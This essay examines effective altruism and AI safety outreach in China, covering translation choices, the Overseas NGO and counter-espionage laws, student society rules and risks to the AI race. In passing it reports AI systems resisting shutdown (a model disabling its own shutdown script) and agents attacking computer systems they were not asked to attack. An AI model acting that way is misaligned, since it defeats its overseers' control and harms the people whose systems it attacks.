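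But Mozi would bring problems of his own. In *Mohism, Ruism, and Effective Altruism*, Kokotajlo, who says he is not a specialist in Chinese philosophy, describes Mozi's movement as militant and opposed to the existing powers. That is a poor association for a group that hopes the Chinese government will leave it alone. Mozi also wanted everybody to take their norms from a single ruler, while effective altruists tend to favour tolerance. His Confucian critic Mengzi complained that to love everyone equally was to have no father. An ancient text describes later Mohists as working until they had no hair left on their shins. Invoking Mozi would make effective altruism sound less foreign, but it would not remove the suggestion of self-sacrifice that bothered 80,000 Hours in the word 利他.

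Quoting a better-chosen philosopher, such as Mozi, may not help much anyway. Letian Wang, a Chinese professional living in Australia, wrote that the movement felt Western more because of how its members behaved than because of its intellectual traditions. Wang found many of them argumentative, overconfident and more eager to talk than to listen. Job opportunities came up on hikes and at house parties, which put anyone who didn't enjoy those at a disadvantage. Wang also asked people to avoid uncommon English words, because a non-native speaker who stops to remember one can miss the rest of the sentence.

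### Outdated books and small groups

Todd also thought that one of the English originals, *Doing Good Better*, paid too much attention to donations and global health. By 2018 he believed that career and policy choices often mattered more than donations, and that catastrophic risks and new technologies were more urgent. He argued that Chinese readers, unlike English speakers, had not yet absorbed the older emphasis, so they could start with the newer one.

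David Moss, a commenter on the post, replied that most of this was an argument against mass media, not translation. He said that if *Doing Good Better* was out of date, people should avoid translating it, or quickly write a better book and translate that. Todd answered that in practice people who translated material then published it, typically as a book or a website of articles. Moss, however, had met organisers of small groups who wanted texts in the local language to share with members and had no plans to publish them widely. He doubted that such groups could grow to 100 people without texts in the local language.

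Wang largely agreed with Todd about personal contact but also wanted a small set of core texts, because ideas are hard to retain without something in writing. Wang preferred professional translators to bilingual volunteers. Todd thought professionals did not know the ideas well enough to choose the terms alone, and suggested pairing each with someone who knew them well. Wang also saw a case for not translating, because the first members would probably be elite students and city professionals who read English comfortably.

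Moss was right about small groups, where a discussion leader who hears a misunderstanding can correct it and reword the text before the next group arrives. People can still copy and share the file, so some risk remains, but far less than with a published book.

### The order Todd recommended

Todd proposed starting with friends, existing members who spoke the language, and their contacts. Organisers would hold small events and aim talks or discussion groups at especially promising audiences. They would choose a speaker who understood the ideas over a famous one who did not. Once the community had around 100 people, it could start writing its own materials and testing them on people it already knew. It would release them to the public only after a lot of testing, preferably as books or podcasts rather than short articles.

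A group nobody has heard of may struggle to find its first 100 people. Todd pointed to a survey of the community in which personal referral was the most common way people had joined and the media played a comparatively small part. But many of those referred could look the movement up in their own language afterwards, and Todd accepted that media coverage might have helped some of them. Another commenter suspected that the mass media had brought in few people because there had been so little coverage. The survey is therefore weak evidence about a country where the movement had hardly any presence.

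It is also unclear who counts towards the 100. The Chinese-speaking community already had a WeChat group of about that size in 2018. If members of the group counted, it was already time to write and test materials. Todd presumably meant people who were much more involved, but he did not say how an organiser would recognise them.

An organiser from the Czech Republic said the advice could be hard to follow. Attending a conference in Oxford would have cost more than a month's disposable income from an academic job, even with a large discount. People who could build a local movement had other things to do, and if they had to wait too long they might lose interest or leave the work to somebody less careful. The organiser considered China "extremely difficult" and not a typical case. Todd replied that the Czech group had partly followed his approach, since its founders already knew the English-speaking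 community well. He also favoured choosing a few places and funding one or two people full-time in each, instead of leaving many small groups with few resources.

### Waiting against acting at once

By 2023 some people thought the caution had gone too far, including the forum user who sarcastically blamed Todd for years of delayed translations. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* complained that Chinese effective altruists had been building a field for more than five years, "and I see no field". It attributed this to a shortage of people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. Todd had given much the same shortage as a reason to wait, but waiting only helps if somebody uses the time to find and train those people.

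China's AI safety field has grown a great deal since then, mostly in universities and state-backed laboratories, so the delay did not prevent its growth. Nobody knows whether more translations would have made it grow sooner.

Delaying outreach can do more good than starting now if the delay makes a bad start less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that successful outreach produces one unit of benefit a year and that a bad start wipes out the first ten years of benefit. A campaign that starts now has a 50% chance of a bad start, so it loses five units on average. A campaign that first spends two years testing its message has a 20% chance, so it loses four units on average, two from the delay and two from the risk of a bad start.

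Over 20 years, starting now gives an even chance of 20 units or 10, an average of 15. Waiting two years gives an 80% chance of 18 units and a 20% chance of 8, an average of 16, so waiting is better. Over five years, starting now gives an even chance of 5 units or nothing, an average of 2.5. Waiting two years gives an 80% chance of 3 units and otherwise nothing, an average of 2.4, so starting now is slightly better.

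| Years that count | Start now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 16.0 |

With these figures the two options are equal at about five years and four months. Outreach about AI risk has to succeed before AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so only the years before then count. Someone who expects such systems in 2045 should probably take Todd's advice, but someone who expects them in 2029 has much less reason to. One of the 2018 commenters made a similar point, that getting people involved sooner might be worth slower uptake later.

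The answer also depends on how much damage a bad start does. The German movement had a poor start by its own account and still grew. If a bad start only halved the benefit for ten years, acting now would produce more benefit even over 20 years (17.5 units, against 17 for waiting). Waiting also has to improve the message considerably. Over 20 years, the two-year delay is worthwhile only if it brings the chance of a bad start below 30%.

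However, Todd never suggested doing nothing while waiting. If private conversations during the two years produced 0.05 units a year, waiting and starting now would each produce 2.5 units over five years. If the conversations produced 0.25 units a year, waiting would produce 2.9 units, compared with 2.5 for starting now. So even people who expect powerful AI soon have a reason to delay a mass campaign, as long as they can talk to useful people now.

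Outreach on AI safety is also more urgent than outreach on effective altruism. A Chinese movement that gave money to global health or worked on farm animal welfare could do good for decades, so it has more reason to get its first message right. AI risk is easier to explain in Chinese, since an engineer can understand what it means for a model to resist being shut down without knowing the term "effective altruism".

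### What has changed since 2018

Todd revised his view in January 2022. He still thought the post had been right about China, Russia and Arabic-speaking countries, but said he might have been too negative about smaller countries with cultures closer to the West. He wished he had stressed the importance of expanding into new languages by building a capable team of native speakers and then investing heavily in it, and praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example. He was more in favour of expansion than in 2018, including mass outreach, though he still wanted better introductory material.

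Since then the Chinese press has itself introduced effective altruism to the public. In November 2026 the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) published a long conversation from the podcast Silicon Valley 101. The article, *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, begins with the American AI company Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public and explains effective altruism as background. The main guest, technology journalist Afra, divides the movement's history into four periods: an early focus on mosquito nets and measurable charity, a turn to future generations around 2015, the loss of its reputation after the disgrace of its donor Sam Bankman-Fried, and the present, when it is best known for AI safety. Afra criticises MacAskill for protecting Bankman-Fried, but rejects the idea that the movement's funding of AI safety hides an agenda. The article would give readers a more current picture of the movement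 than *Doing Good Better* does.

Later that month, the Chinese business site Huxiu gave its readers a very different introduction by reprinting an article from a WeChat account. 虎嗅网's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026) traces Anthropic's origins through the charity evaluator GiveWell and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its first chapter opens by claiming that every successful modern cult begins with jargon that makes believers feel they belong and are superior. The article treats AI safety as the product of a closed circle of friends and investors.

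Both articles call effective altruism 有效利他主义, the translation that 80,000 Hours criticised in 2018, though the Taiwanese article writes it in traditional characters. This literal translation is still in use, and in these articles at least, journalists introduced it to readers without help from a translation campaign. The translations of "existential risk" are better. 钛媒体 uses 存在风险, "existence risk", which does not sound like the zombie game, and 商傳媒 uses 全球災難性風險, "global catastrophic risk". Both articles translate longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, as 长期主义 (長期主義 in traditional characters), which is also an "-ism".

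Todd's case for waiting was strongest while few people in China had heard of effective altruism, but outreach there can no longer start fresh. If other people are already writing the first articles, waiting two more years may not lower the chance of a bad first impression. If that chance stays at 50%, the calculation gives 13 units over 20 years for waiting and 15 for starting now.

This strengthens the case for the few accurate texts in good Chinese that Moss and Wang wanted in 2018. A student who has read that effective altruism is a cult, or a journalist writing about the movement, could check that claim against them. A mass campaign would still not be a good idea, because a foreign movement that responds to accusations of being a cult with a publicity drive may only draw more attention to the accusations.

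AI safety is different because Chinese regulators have already written about loss of control in official documents, in their own words. A Chinese researcher who wants to discuss it can quote those documents without having to coin a translation or cite a foreign philosopher.

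## How Chinese law and politics limit outreach

A Chinese professor who quotes a regulator's framework on loss of control over AI takes little legal risk. A foreign foundation that wants to pay for the professor's students to discuss the same framework must find a Chinese partner, file with the police and use someone else's bank account. The law mostly regulates who organises a project, who pays for it and whom it recruits, so a project can be illegal even if the government welcomes its subject.

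### The law on overseas NGOs

The most important statute is the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2016), usually called the Overseas NGO Law in English. It came into force in January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, led the drafting, according to *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities* on NPC Observer, a website that tracks Chinese legislation. Officials see foreign NGOs as a security issue first and a civil society issue second, according to ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law*.

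The law covers foundations, think tanks, social groups and other non-profits set up outside mainland China. That includes groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024). An AI safety charity in London and a grant-making foundation in California would both be covered. Such groups may work on science, education, health, the environment and a few other areas of public benefit. They may not carry out or fund political activities, and the law doesn't define "political".

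An overseas NGO can work in China legally by opening a representative office. To open one, it needs two years of real activity abroad and the approval of a supervising body, which is a government department or state-linked organisation from an official list. It then applies to the police, who have 60 days to decide. Every year the office must submit its plans and spending to the supervisor for approval, and the police inspect it.

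Finding a supervisor is the hardest part of registering. Departments worry about being liable for a foreign group's activities, and the law sets no clear deadline for their answer, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026). Foreign NGOs had 728 registered offices in China in March 2026, and the 62 that opened in 2025 were the most in five years.

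The alternative is a temporary activity, which can last up to a year. The NGO needs a Chinese partner, such as a public university or a registered social organisation. The partner must file the agreement, budget and funding sources with the police at least 15 days before the start, and the money must go through the partner's bank account. Formally, the filing only notifies the police, but ICNL reports that they sometimes ask for more information or decline to accept it, which amounts to refusing permission.

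Under either arrangement, the NGO may not solicit donations or recruit members in mainland China. The ban on recruiting is a serious obstacle for effective altruism as a movement, because even a foreign organisation with a registered office could not legally sign up Chinese members. The ban matters less for a foreign AI safety institute that wants to compare testing methods with a laboratory, because that work does not require members.

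Technical groups also have an easier route. Morgan Lewis reports that since January 2026, the authorities in Lin-gang, a development zone in Shanghai, have been able to act as supervisor for foreign technology groups. They also offer subsidies and help with access to the international internet for research. But an office can only carry out the activities listed on its registration, and only in the area listed there, so one in Shanghai could not automatically run projects in Beijing.

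Overseas schools (including universities), academic organisations and research institutes in natural science and engineering are exempt, and can work with their Chinese counterparts under the separate state rules for such exchanges. The exemption does not list foundations or think tanks. A computer science department at a British university may therefore be able to work with a Chinese university in ways that the charity funding it can't.

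An NGO that works in China without registering or filing has to stop and may lose the money involved. It then can't open an office or run a temporary activity for five years. In serious cases the police can detain the people directly responsible for up to ten days. The same penalties apply to Chinese people and organisations that knowingly take its money or act for it.

Penalties are higher for funding political activities, illegally obtaining state secrets or spreading information that harms national interests. Detention can last up to 15 days, and the Ministry of Public Security can put the NGO on an "unwelcome list", which bars it from working in China again. Being put on this list is similar to the blacklisting that 80,000 Hours warned about.

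The rules may become stricter. In June 2026 the legislature was reviewing a draft law that would let state prosecutors bring public interest lawsuits against foreign organisations whose unlawful acts harm China's national interests, according to China Daily's *Revised draft law to secure natl interests* (2026).

### Charity and fundraising

A group that Chinese people set up without a foreign parent comes under different rules. The National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lets it apply to the local civil affairs department to register as a charity. A year after registering, it can apply for the further certificate it needs to raise money from the public. It can raise money online only through platforms that the government has chosen.

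The 2023 amendments added that charity work takes place under the leadership of the Communist Party. Chinese charities can still work with overseas organisations and individuals, but they must now report this cooperation every year.

An overseas organisation doesn't count as a charity under China's Charity Law, so it can only raise money in China through a Chinese partner, as the law firm Zhong Lun's *PRC's New Charity Law* explains. A group of effective altruists in Shanghai who wanted to collect public donations for mosquito nets would need to work through a certified charity or become one.

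ICNL estimates that between a third and two-thirds of Chinese grassroots non-profits, depending on the place, can't register as non-profits, mostly because no official body will supervise them. They register as businesses or work unregistered. In 2021 the Ministry of Civil Affairs banned all public and private bodies from supporting illegal social organisations, so an unregistered group may have trouble finding partners.

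### Counter-espionage

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, can apply to people who have had no contact with an intelligence agency. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include stealing or illegally providing state secrets or any other documents or data "related to national security or interests". The foreign party can be any overseas organisation or individual. The law doesn't define "national interests".

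This law poses more risk to outreach on AI safety than to outreach on effective altruism. A foreign AI safety researcher might ask an engineer in Hangzhou how well an unreleased model did on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a state security officer could easily regard the answer as data related to national security. A student who explains the evidence on malaria to a visiting effective altruist doesn't run that risk.

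State security officers can inspect phones and computers with approval from a city-level official. They can question a suspect for up to eight hours, or 24 in complex cases. Espionage that falls short of a crime is punishable by up to 15 days' detention and a fine, normally at most 50,000 yuan. Anyone who knowingly gives a spy money, premises or other help faces the same penalty. Officers can also use these powers against other acts that endanger national security.

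The Ministry of State Security has tried to reassure foreign companies that the Counter-Espionage Law targets only a few activities and won't affect normal business, according to Global Times' *Counter-Espionage Law won't affect foreign enterprises' legitimate operations* (2023). But *关于《中华人民共和国反间谍法（修订草案）》的说明* (Wu, 2023), the official explanation of the draft to lawmakers, had described counter-espionage more broadly, as essentially a struggle against infiltration and subversion. That description gives people promoting a foreign movement more reason to worry than it gives companies doing ordinary business.

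### Websites, books and student societies

Publishing online in China requires a licence. Under the 2016 rules, the authorities can shut down an unlicensed publisher's website, delete its content, confiscate the equipment and fine the publisher up to ten times its illegal gains, according to Haynes Boone's *New Regulations on Internet Publishing in China*. The rules also ban foreign investment. Licensed publishers must keep their servers in mainland China and get approval before cooperating with foreign parties, according to Haynes Boone. A student's post about a book may not count as publishing, but a website that edits and releases a series of translations might.

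The State Council's *Administrative Regulation on Publishing (Revised in 2024)* (2024) governs printed books, and its latest version took effect in January 2025. The Chinese publisher of a foreign book has to satisfy the authorities that the text is acceptable, so a translation is probably the legally safest kind of mass outreach for a foreign author.

The rules for student societies are the strictest. The Party group of the Education Ministry and the Communist Youth League issued national rules in 2020, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *上海交通大学学生社团建设管理办法* (2020). Universities are still updating their own versions. Beijing Normal University's *北京师范大学院系级团组织学生社团工作实施细则* (2025) requires 30 founding students, above the national minimum of 20.

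The national rules, *高校学生社团建设管理方法* (2026), require every student society to have a supervising unit within the university and a staff adviser, and to pass a yearly review. Universities must refuse a society that is an unapproved branch of an outside organisation or that combines students from several universities. In principle, societies may not deal with foreign matters without the approval of the university's Party committee, and may not accept outside money. They also need approval for their websites and social media accounts.

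These rules affect effective altruism and AI safety differently. A student society for volunteering and public welfare, or for political thought, must have Party members as its adviser and student leader. Societies for academic subjects and technology don't have this requirement. A student group on effective altruism would probably count as public welfare, while one on AI risk could register as academic.

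Joint Chinese-foreign institutions are supposed to follow the same rules by analogy. The rules were already in force when the NYU Shanghai fellowship had problems with official approval.

### A foreign foundation and a reading group in Beijing

Suppose a foundation in California wants to spend $5,000 on a reading group about AI risk at Peking University, covering books, meals and two speakers' flights.

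The foundation can do very little of this directly. It can publish a reading list on its own website and pay staff in its home country to write discussion notes. But it can't send money to the student who runs the group, even if the student asks for it, because a foreign NGO without an office or a filing may not fund anyone in mainland China to carry out activities for it.

The university can act as the Chinese partner, but a student society can't, because students may not sign agreements with outside organisations without approval. Under the Overseas NGO Law and Peking University's *北京大学学生社团管理办法* (2019), the legal route would look roughly like this:

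1. At least 20 students apply to form a society, with a university department as host and a member of its staff as adviser.
2. The university agrees to take the foundation's money and signs a written agreement with it.
3. The university files the activity with the Beijing police at least 15 days before the first meeting.
4. The foundation pays the money into the university's account, and the society tells its members where it came from.
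5. The society applies separately, and in advance, to invite each foreign speaker.
6. Within 30 days of the end, the foundation and the university report to the police on what they did and how they spent the money.

If the group wants to continue for a second year, the university has to file again. The society may never join the foundation or act as its local branch. Students who just meet as friends, without forming a society, may still need permission. Tsinghua University's *清华大学学生课外活动管理规定*, for example, requires approval for activities with foreign links even when individual students organise them.

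A professor could avoid much of this by running the reading group as a joint seminar with a foreign university, under the exemption for academic exchanges. The foundation could support the foreign university's side of the work. But the law also bans covert funding, so the foundation would need legal advice before any of its money reached Beijing.

If something goes wrong, the foundation is rarely the only one that has to answer for it.

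| What goes wrong | Who may have to answer for it |
|---|---|
| The foundation sends money straight to a student | The foundation, its responsible staff and the student |
| The society hosts a foreign speaker without approval | The student leader, the adviser and the host department |
| The police decide that the foundation is funding political activity | The foundation and the people directly responsible |
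| A member gives the foundation confidential test results from an AI company | The member, and possibly the foundation's staff, for espionage |

In the second case the university handles the matter itself. It can criticise the society publicly, suspend it or dissolve it, and discipline the students responsible. A student mainly responsible for a society's closure can't lead another one. An adviser therefore has good reason to refuse a harmless event if the paperwork is late.

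### Why a movement is more exposed

Effective altruism groups recruit members, encourage them to donate and stay in touch with organisations abroad. A local group that did all this openly could break Chinese rules on recruitment, fundraising and foreign branches, whatever ideas it promoted.

80,000 Hours also argued that a one-party state is often wary of non-governmental groups that seek change from the grassroots. Effective altruism asks people to decide for themselves which problems matter most and reorganise their careers around the answer. The Communist Party claims the right to lead charity work and student life, so a movement with its own priorities and foreign leaders looks like a competitor. A name ending in "-ism" strengthens that impression, but a new name wouldn't change where the movement's money came from or who could join.

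AI safety outreach can do without most of the activities that Chinese law restricts, and the state wants AI models tested. Outreach on AI safety loses this advantage over outreach on effective altruism if its organisers try to build a movement. A foreign-funded network of AI safety clubs at ten Chinese universities would have the same legal problems as a network of effective altruism clubs, including the ban on societies that cover several universities.

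### Foreign groups that lasted and groups that did not

Experience with other causes supports this. When the NGO law was still a draft, experts told the South China Morning Post that the government wanted to give useful foreign groups more room and drive out those it considered dangerous (*China's controversial new law on foreign NGOs to include greater police oversight*). The results since then largely fit that description. Trade and industry associations made up nearly 80% of the offices that registered in 2021, and about half of the temporary activities between 2018 and 2022 involved education, according to ICNL. The police have also pressured foreign groups to stop working with Chinese organisations that they associate with rights issues.

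Several foreign groups have operated in China for decades. The conservation charity WWF has worked to protect pandas there since 1980, and the Gates Foundation opened a Beijing office in 2007 and has worked with health officials on tuberculosis and HIV. Animals Asia, a Hong Kong charity, opened a bear sanctuary near Chengdu in the early 2000s and was still running it two decades later. All three work closely with government bodies on problems that officials also want to solve, or at least have no strong reason to ignore.

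By contrast, in January 2016, before the new law took effect, the authorities detained Peter Dahlin, the Swedish co-founder of a Beijing group that trained and supported rights lawyers. They held him for about three weeks and then deported him. Wang Quanzhang, a Chinese lawyer who had co-founded the group with Dahlin, was already in detention, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for subversion.

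Ordinary business can also become a national security case. *重案公布！伸向新疆的“黑手”*, an official account on the website of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, describes a Shenzhen consultancy that checked supply chains for foreign clients. An overseas NGO hired it, then asked for increasingly detailed information about forced labour in Xinjiang, which the Chinese government denies exists. It says the head of the firm, surnamed Li, suspected what the information was for but continued for the money. The article presents this as a new method of harming national security, and the institute evidently wanted its scientists to read about it.

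These cases suggest that the subject matters more than the foreign connection. But the groups that lasted were also large, patient and well connected, and a small AI safety charity has none of those advantages. Effective altruism is hard to classify because it combines global health and animal welfare, which have been fairly safe, with a general claim about how people should live. The movement would probably do better in China as separate projects on particular problems.

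### Who bears the risk

The law treats foreigners and Chinese citizens very differently in practice. A foreign visitor who breaks the Counter-Espionage Law may be prosecuted, but for lesser offences the worst outcome is usually deportation and a ten-year ban on returning, which can end a career as a China specialist. A Chinese colleague has to stay and deal with the police, their university and their employer.

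The Ministry of State Security can also temporarily stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if it thinks they may harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests once abroad. It can do this without suspecting them of a crime. An engineer who knows how a leading laboratory trains its models could plausibly fall under this rule.

Informal pressure also limits outreach. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading Chinese AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. This was not a formal ban, but young researchers who see senior colleagues turn down invitations will probably be more reluctant to attend a workshop in California.

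Moving the meeting to a third country doesn't completely remove the legal risk. According to ICNL, some police bureaus reportedly apply the Overseas NGO Law to foreign groups that fund or work with Chinese non-profits outside mainland China, although the law only covers activities inside it. Nobody knows how common this is. A foreign charity that pays for a Chinese non-profit to attend a conference in Singapore should at least ask the non-profit whether a filing is needed.

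The Chinese participants in a project usually know more than foreigners about what their university will tolerate, and they have much more to lose, so foreigners shouldn't decide on their own how much risk the project should take. A photograph of a dinner, a list of participants or a grant announcement may be good publicity for a foundation but cause serious problems for a student named or pictured in it.

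### How far official approval helps

Supporters of outreach can reply that much of this worry is out of date, at least for AI safety. Regulators have published frameworks on loss of control over AI, Xi Jinping has spoken about it, and state laboratories study it. A professor can cite all of this when proposing a seminar on the subject, and a university official who approves the seminar can cite it if a superior asks why.

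That is a real change since 2018, and it protects research, testing and teaching within Chinese institutions fairly well. It also gives registered Chinese groups some room to influence policy. ICNL notes that no formal rule prevents non-profits from lobbying on legislation, and trade associations, foundations and some grassroots groups do so by inviting officials to meetings, supporting research or submitting proposals. A Chinese association could probably suggest, without getting into trouble, that companies publish their safety tests.

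Independent advocacy has much less protection. The government approves of discussing AI risks as it defines them, which include threats to political stability and hostile foreign forces as well as loss of control over AI. That approval doesn't extend to a public campaign against a state-backed laboratory or a petition for China to stop training larger models. If a foreign foundation paid for the campaign, the police could treat it as political activity, and the organisers could not defend themselves by pointing out that Xi is also worried about loss of control.

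## Whether outreach could make the AI race worse

A faster AI race would endanger everyone, whereas legal trouble mostly affects the people who take part in a project. Critics worry that outreach could speed up the race because warnings about AI also advertise it, and because some safety techniques make models more capable. Chinese listeners may also see a call for caution as an American attempt to hold their country back. If outreach does persuade them, China might slow down while American companies carry on.

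### Warnings that make AI sound like a prize

A speaker who says that AI could end humanity is also saying that it will be extremely powerful. An official in the audience may decide to regulate it or decide that China needs to develop it first.

The usual example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's top player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

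AlphaGo is a poor test of what warnings do, though. Ministries can hardly draft a national plan in two months, so the match against Ke Jie probably didn't prompt the plan, although the earlier match may have. More importantly, the government was responding to being behind, after a foreign company won a famous Chinese game in public. Nobody was warning China about the dangers of AI, as a reading group on loss of control would.

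People who took AI's power seriously have sometimes responded by building it or by trying to deny it to a rival, and there is no obvious reason to think Chinese listeners would be different. Under President Biden, the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced chips and expertise. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this was partly because of a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, would gain irreversible dominance. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, according to Transformer, but their company is now one of the strongest competitors in the race.

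How much a warning could worsen the race depends on what China's leaders already want. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng) and preventing its risks. The term can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. Concordia AI's 2024 report found that local governments in the three biggest AI hubs had issued policies on AGI or large models, mostly to speed up development. But the national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mainly about spreading AI through industry and public services. A JPMorgan analysis quoted in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) likewise describes China as competing on "cost, openness and distribution" while the United States leads in capability.

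China's leaders therefore want to be strong in AI, but it is less clear that they are putting reaching AGI first above all their other goals, so a careless message from a foreign charity could do some harm. The harm would probably be small, because they already hear the same message from much more prominent sources. In September 2026, for example, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported.

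People doing outreach can still choose what to emphasise. Saying that "the first country to build this will dominate the world" gives listeners a reason to speed up, whereas the warning that "nobody who builds this knows how to control it" applies equally to whoever comes first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, frames the warning in a way that listeners can act on, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

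It is harder to introduce effective altruism without giving people the message that could worsen the race. An introduction usually has to explain why AI deserves more attention than malaria or nuclear war, and the answer is that AI could be the most powerful technology ever. An engineer can show colleagues a model disabling its own shutdown script without mentioning the fate of civilisation.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

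Safety research is dual-use when its results can also make AI systems more capable or more dangerous. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, explains how three techniques can have this effect.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it works just as well for teaching a model Communist Party ideology. An evaluation of how well a model carries out cyberattacks can become a training target for a developer who wants a better attacker. Interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are cheaper to build but no safer. Such designs would particularly help Chinese companies that can't buy enough chips.

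RAND also worries that, even if no technique leaks, better safety measures may encourage riskier use, just as better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage people to drive faster. An army might put a somewhat more reliable AI system into a role where it would never have trusted the old one. A similar concern arose with permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared the idea behind them with the Soviet Union but refused to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

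RAND accepts that China's excellent researchers will discover most of these things anyway, but points out that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI research speeds up. That concern was reasonable in January 2025 and is stronger now that AI models do a growing share of the work of developing new models.

Still, the risks differ a great deal by topic. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sorted topics by four dangers. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then looked at four areas of research.

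| Area | What could go wrong | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Inspectors learn about a rival's chips or data-centre security | Check only facts that both sides already know, with openly developed tools |
| Protocols (shared rules and good practice) | Governments bend the rules to suit their own companies | Write down what both sides already understand |
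| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | The same tools speed up ordinary AI development | Share general software for running tests |
| Evaluations (tests of models) | Testers reveal how to get the most out of a model | Test for harmless subjects, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not rule out work on either of the harder two. Their best example of the problem with evaluations is the instruction to "think step by step". Testers can use it to find out the most a model can do, but it also improves the model's performance, and some developers have built it into their products. A tester who shares a new technique of this kind with a rival may therefore help the rival improve its models.

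Chinese and Western researchers already have much of this contact without any outreach campaign. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese researchers overtook British ones in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, although most American safety papers have none. Researchers at Chinese laboratories can also read whatever Western researchers publish.

American companies accuse Chinese ones of learning far more through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, told Congress about the practice in April 2026. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges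 with its models. China's commerce ministry has called such accusations groundless and says many AI companies use distillation. If the accusations are even roughly right, an interpretability seminar in Shanghai adds very little to what Chinese companies already learn from American models.

The risk from dual use is therefore real for joint technical projects at the frontier and close to zero for most other outreach. A translated book about loss of control contains no techniques, and neither does a talk on why a company should publish its tests before releasing a model. A foundation that funds doctoral research on interpretability falls in between, since its students learn skills that any AI company would pay for. The foundation could reduce the risk by favouring research on verification or on the non-technical topics that RAND prefers, such as risk management and which capabilities should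 count as red lines. China also has experience to offer on these topics, since all three of its regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still discussing.

### Calls for caution from supporters of export controls

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, then that companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts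 Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

The same essay asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Amodei warned that Americans and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead, according to ABC News. He also wrote that slowing down globally would require China's cooperation.

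Chinese commentators noticed the combination. A Global Times editorial the next day called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector" and said it was full of provisions for containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that leaders always want everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder, and predicted that no American company would really slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not produced an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, at a research academy under the commerce ministry, blamed zero-sum thinking but said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate.

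The foreign ministry's reply was milder than the headlines suggested. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He was responding to a question about an essay that called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, so we can't tell from his answer how Beijing would respond to a slowdown without the controls. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer argues that the reaction probably reflects geopolitics and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

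Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society pointed out a difficulty in a comment to ABC News: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" China's safety officials would probably ask the same question, since their latest framework lists foreign export controls as a safety risk.

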